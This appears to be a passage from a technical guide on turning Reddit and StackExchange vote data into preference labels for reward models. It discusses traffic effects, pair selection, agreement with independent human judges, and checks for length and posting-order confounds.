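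In vote data, traffic alone could have the same effect. Suppose there are three types of answer, A, B and C, and individual votes favour A over B by a gap of 0.03, B over C by 0.03 and A over C by 0.06. These gaps are consistent with one quality number for each type. Now suppose A and C usually appear together in threads where they get 3 votes in total, A and B where they get 13, and B and C where they get 351. A majority exaggerates the gap more when there are more votes, so the hard labels have log-odds of about 0.09 for A over C, 0.09 for A over B and 0.45 for B over C. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each pair puts A about 0.24 above C and B about 0.30 above C. It therefore ranks B first, although A would win most individual votes against either B or C. Soft labels avoid this reversal because their expected values don't depend on traffic.

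The mix of pairs also affects the ranking. In Xing's example, B stays ahead of A as long as the dataset has more than one B-C pair for every three A-B pairs and three A-C pairs. A score threshold that keeps every B-C pair but only half of the A-B and A-C pairs makes the error larger.

### Which pairs to choose

A builder who caps the number of pairs per thread also has to decide which pairs to keep. Pairing the top answer with the bottom one gives the clearest contrast. In their paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues examine similar rules, in which a developer draws N responses from a language model and pairs the best with either a random other response or the worst.

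They derive an exact target for a simplified case, in which the rejected response is a separate random draw. When each individual response is rare, the learned reward is approximately

r = (N - 1) × log F + constant,

where F is the share of responses that are no better than this one. The ranking is correct, but the size of the gaps depends on N. Between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the gap is 0.59 for N = 2, 2.4 for N = 5 and 29 for N = 50. If a builder pairs each thread's top answer with another answer, long threads would similarly teach much larger gaps than short ones, even if readers' opinions were the same.

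This is only a rough guide to real threads. When the rejected response comes from the same N candidates, the labels never conflict and an unlimited model has no finite fit. For models with bounded rewards, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the difference from the simplified target shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N - 1). That doesn't help much on StackExchange, where the posts Rosset and colleagues used averaged about 3.4 answers. People answering the same question also don't write independently of one another.

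Larger N widens the gaps but narrows the range of comparisons. If every pair matches a thread's top answer with its bottom answer, no pair compares two middling answers. Such comparisons then contribute nothing to the Bradley-Terry loss, and the model must rank middling answers using features learned from other pairs. Rosset and colleagues showed how much the range of comparisons can matter by testing whether models could pick out the most upvoted StackExchange answer from a list that included about 40 answers to related questions. The score was the average of 1 divided by that answer's rank. A model trained only on vote pairs scored 0.31, and adding off-topic losing answers to the training data raised this to 0.64.

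In Pukdee and colleagues' simulations, large N was better when labels were scarce. With 8,192 or more training pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real prompts and responses from a language model, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 matched 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and small N never did clearly better. Vote labels are cheap and plentiful, which favours choosing pairs at random from each thread over always using the top and bottom answers.

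Pukdee and colleagues also measured this trade-off on vote data in their other 2026 paper. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests to language models. Their measure of connectivity is low if two possible reward functions agree on the training pairs but differ on the test pairs.

| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
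|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit votes) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

SHP had the highest connectivity even though none of its pairs cross threads, because the reward model's shared features link the threads. It also had the smallest gaps, and training on it gave lower accuracy than training on UltraFeedback's own training set. The test labels came from another reward model, not from people, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model. Still, the results suggest that Reddit pairs cover a wide range of comparisons, and that selecting only the most lopsided pairs may lose some of that advantage.

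## Checking the labels against independent judgments

To check whether vote labels match head-to-head preferences, a builder can show people the same pairs without the scores and ask them to choose. In *GuessTheKarma* (2018), Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues ran this test with pictures posted on Reddit.

### A game with hidden scores

Players of an online game saw two image posts from the same subreddit, with their titles. They chose the one they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes, and saw the scores only after answering. The game picked the pairs, so players couldn't seek out the images they cared about most. In about a week, players made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

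Most players preferred the higher-scoring image in 68.0% of the pairs, with a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%. View counts from Imgur, the site that hosted many of the images, did about as well, at 64.7%.

How well scores predicted the majority's choice depended heavily on the size of the score gap. Glenski and colleagues ranked each post by score within its subreddit. When an image from the top 5% was paired with one from the bottom half, the majority chose the higher-scoring image nearly 90% of the time. Scores also predicted the majority's choice well whenever the two images were at least 60 percentile points apart. The researchers concluded that score differences within the top quarter are not meaningful.

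The 68% depends on the mix of pairs. Most pairs were less than 20 percentile points apart, which lowers the average, and so few were far apart that the 90% figure is uncertain. Every pair included at least one image from the top quarter, because early testers complained that pairs of low-scoring images were too hard. A builder who pairs every answer in a thread will include pairs of low-scoring answers.

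Individual players agreed with Reddit much less than the majority did. A player's own preference matched the higher-scoring image only 54.0% of the time. Players' guesses about the votes were right 60.6% of the time, so they could tell to some extent when Reddit's taste would differ from their own. They also disagreed with one another, and only 10% of the image pairs had an agreement statistic (Fleiss' kappa) above 0.40, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18.

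### How many raters a Reddit score is worth

An accuracy of 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree. If every pair split the population 60 to 40, a majority of five random people would pick the more popular image 68% of the time, which matches Reddit's accuracy. With a 75 to 25 split on every pair, a single random person would pick it 75% of the time, more often than Reddit.

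*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* turns this comparison into a measure called rater equivalence, the smallest number of independent raters whose combined choices predict another person's choice as well as the label does.

To calculate it for the image game, the researchers repeatedly drew small panels from the people who had judged each pair and used each panel's choices to predict one more person's choice. They used the other pairs to set the probability for each prediction. For example, if the leading image won the next vote 58% of the time after panels split two to one, the prediction for a two-to-one panel is 58%. They treated Reddit's score in the same way, which gave the higher-scoring image about a 57.5% chance of being chosen. This is somewhat above the 54.0% in the original analysis, perhaps because the two analyses weighted the pairs differently. They scored every prediction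 with logarithmic loss, which Bradley-Terry training also uses.

Reddit's score did as well as a panel averaging 2.39 raters per pair, with three raters on 39% of the pairs and two on the rest, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes.

The result depends on how well the researchers convert the panel's votes into a probability. When they used the raw vote share, a single vote became a prediction of 100%, and the loss penalized it heavily whenever the next person disagreed. Reddit's equivalence then rose to 11.41 raters, but only because the panels predicted worse.

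In Bradley-Terry terms, a 57.5% chance is an average quality gap of only 0.30.

These results are for images and posts, and votes on answers could match independent judgments more or less closely. Two answers in a thread respond to the same question, while the game's images could come from different years and reach very different audiences. The test also used no time filter. However, anyone can judge a picture in seconds, while readers may upvote a wrong answer because it sounds right. The players may also have had different tastes from the original voters, since many came from a subreddit about web games.

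### Comparable tests on text

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields for a small test and showed them pairs of answers from two subreddits, one for simple explanations and one for history. One answer in each pair had many upvotes and the other had fewer.

| Field | Experts | Pairs | Expert choices that matched the votes |
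|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 5 | 80% |
| Biology | 3 | 10 | 77% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Economics | 2 | 10 | 60% |
| Law | 1 | 10 | 60% |
| Physics | 2 | 10 | 50% |
| Technology | 1 | 10 | 40% |

Averaged across fields, experts agreed with the votes 62.4% of the time. Counting every judgment equally gives 74 out of 115, or 64%. With only 65 pairs, the margin of error is about 12 points, and the figures for single fields are too uncertain to rank the fields. Still, individual experts agreed with the votes more often than individual players did in the image game.

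Some of the disagreement may reflect different standards, since experts are not typical readers. In their written reasons, the experts mentioned factual accuracy almost twice as often as crowd workers did in an earlier study, where the crowd workers cared more about conciseness and specific detail. Low agreement with experts is a bigger concern for a builder who wants factual answers than for one who wants to predict what forum readers like.

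In *StoryER*, Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022) had eight people rate each of 200 fictional stories from Reddit on a scale of 1 to 5. Half the stories had at least 50 upvotes, and the other half had no upvotes or a negative score. The highly upvoted stories got higher ratings on average. This supports the labels only when the gap in votes is extreme, and a difference in averages doesn't show how often the labels are right for individual pairs.

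### Why accuracy on held-out votes is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on vote pairs kept out of training. In 2023, Stanford reported that its 3-billion-parameter SteamSHP-XL model was right on 72.8% of its test data, and that a 780-million-parameter version was right on 72.0%. In mid-2025, Fein and colleagues reported 78% for their best trained models on LitBench, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without special training.

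More recent scores on LitBench are lower. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six open reward models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which scored between 57% and 70%. The paper's own best model also reached 70%, although its training data included LitBench pairs among many other kinds. A model trained only on LitBench may do better because it has learned more about good stories, or because it has learned what Reddit voters and the dataset's filters favour. Test accuracy can't show which, because the test labels have the same faults as the training labels.

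*The Myopia of Crowds* reports that StackExchange voters are more likely to choose an answer after the asker has accepted it than before. If askers tend to accept answers written in a certain style, a model can learn to prefer that style, and a test labeled from the same kind of votes will reward it for doing so. Stanford warns that herding may make its labels differ from what independent voters would choose.

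Suppose that labels match the majority of independent readers 68% of the time, as in the image game, and that a model matches the labels 78% of the time. The model could then agree with readers on anywhere from 46% to 90% of the pairs. The figure is 90% if the model differs from the labels only where they are wrong, 46% if it differs only where they are right, and 60% if its differences are unrelated to the labels' errors. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* states more generally that nobody can recover the true accuracy without an assumption about how the two sets of errors are related.

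Tests on other data show that held-out accuracy can be misleading. In 2023, Rosset and colleagues took a model trained only on StackExchange votes and tested it on WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between answers. The model agreed with people 51.1% of the time, while always choosing the longer answer matched their choices 56.7% of the time. Some of the failure may be due to the model's small size, about 220 million parameters, and to unfamiliar text, since many of the answers came from a language model.

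Chen and colleagues' main model got 73.9% on held-out vote pairs. Its scores correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings of the 200 Reddit stories, so it had learned something that independent readers recognise. But it gave fairy tales an average score of 0.23 and text from books 0.29, both below the 0.35 it gave to low-voted Reddit stories. The researchers attributed this to differences in writing style.

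Fein and colleagues also tested one of their reward models on new stories. For each of 40 prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote stories, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The researchers asked 46 crowd workers in the US and UK to choose between the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

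The 78% counts labels that combine many votes and the 57% counts individual choices, so the drop is not purely a loss of accuracy. The model would score about 57% if people split 57 to 41 on every pair and it always matched the majority, but also if people nearly all agreed on each pair and it was wrong on about two pairs in five. The machine-written stories may also have been more alike than stories by different people. However, pairs that match the best of a large set against the worst should be the easiest for the model to get right, so its agreement on ordinary pairs is probably lower. With only 40 prompts, the margin of error could be as large as 15 points.

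### Checks that need no new judgments

The simplest check a builder can run before paying any judges is to predict each label by always choosing the longer answer. This rule matched the label in 65.25% of the LitBench pairs before Fein and colleagues balanced them. A high figure doesn't prove that the labels are biased, since readers may want fuller answers. But if a reward model does only slightly better than the rule, it may have learned little except length. To find out what else the model has learned, the builder can measure its accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length.

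Other features should be checked the same way. Spangher and colleagues test whether a feature reflects something outside the text, such as the time of posting, and whether it is only a proxy for another feature, as first-person language might be for a popular genre. All pairs from one question belong in the same split, as they do for a reward model.

The builder should train a separate classifier to predict, from the text alone, which of two answers was posted later. The training pairs should come from the data before any time filter and include pairs where the earlier answer won. In filtered data the later answer always wins, so predicting the order is the same as predicting the label. An accuracy near 50% suggests that the text doesn't reveal the order.

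If the classifier does much better, the builder can run it on the filtered pairs. Suppose it identifies the later answer, which is also the one labeled as preferred, in 65% of them. It then gets 65% of the labels right without having been trained on votes. If a reward model scores 72% on the same pairs, most of its accuracy may come from detecting signs of late posting, unless later answers really are better, which only human judges can establish.

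A related check compares the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers posted within a few minutes of each other with its accuracy on the rest. Answers posted minutes apart had similar exposure, and SHP includes the delay for each pair. If accuracy is clearly lower on the closely timed pairs, the model probably relies on signs of posting order. If it is higher, long delays have probably made the other labels less reliable.

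The two groups should have similar score ratios, since close contests are harder to predict regardless of the delay. With 620 pairs in each group and an accuracy of about 72%, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is 5 percentage points.

The builder should also plot accuracy against the score ratio, as Stanford recommends. If wide leads reflect strong preferences, accuracy should start near 50% for ratios just above 1 and rise with the ratio. A flat curve suggests that the size of a lead is only weakly related to preference. In that case, a higher score threshold would remove data without improving the labels, and soft labels would record differences in strength that don't exist. A drop at the highest ratios may mean that exposure or herding produced the biggest leads.

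A rising curve is weaker evidence that the labels are sound, because herding can also widen the lead of whatever style voters notice first. It is also useful to plot separate curves for threads with few and many answers, because *The Myopia of Crowds* reports that voters in 250 StackExchange communities relied more on simple cues as the number of answers grew.

### Asking people to judge a sample

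A direct way to check the labels is to have several people judge a random sample of pairs from the finished dataset. The sample should include at most one pair per thread, and each answer should be equally likely to appear on the left. Judges should see the question and both answers, but no scores, dates, author names, badges or accepted marks.

A sample of 400 pairs gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points for the share of labels that match the judges' majority. With 100 pairs the margin is about 10 points, and with 1,600 it is about 2.5. Adding judges makes each pair's majority more reliable but doesn't make up for having few pairs.

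The cost and time required depend on the material. Xu and colleagues paid specialists $3.25 per question, and each question took them 15 to 30 minutes. At those rates, three judgments on each of 400 pairs would cost $3,900 and take 300 to 600 hours. Short answers about everyday topics would take much less time to judge, and ordinary forum readers would be more suitable judges than specialists.

As in the image game, the builder can also ask judges to guess which answer got more votes. If their guesses match the labels much more often than their preferences do, the labels reflect a taste that the judges recognise but don't share.

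The builder should compare the labels with individual judges as well as with the majority. Two invented datasets illustrate why:

| How judges split on every pair | Labels that match the majority | Labels that match one random judge | Two random judges who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 100% | 60% | 52% |
| 90 to 10 | 70% | 66% | 82% |

In the 60-to-40 dataset, the labels already match individual judges as often as any label could, and the builder only needs soft labels to show that the contests are close. In the 90-to-10 dataset, the labels match individual judges slightly more often, at 66%, but well below what is possible, since one judge's choice predicts another's 82% of the time. The builder should look for errors in these labels, starting with exposure and the score threshold. If the question has a right answer, checking the labels against it is better than polling more judges.

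Individual judges can differ greatly from the overall result. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to the votes of each of 115 people who had compared language models. The average correlation between a person's ranking of the models and the overall ranking was only 0.04. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo, the rating system used in chess, so the fitting method probably accounts for much of the apparent disagreement.

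The same sample can test the reward model, as long as its threads were not in the training data. The pairs where the model and the label differ are the most informative. If the model matches 78% of the labels, it differs from them on 88 of the 400 pairs. If the judges agree with the model on at least 54 of these, that is reasonable evidence that training has corrected more errors than it added. If they agree with the label on at least 54, the model has lost information that was in the votes.
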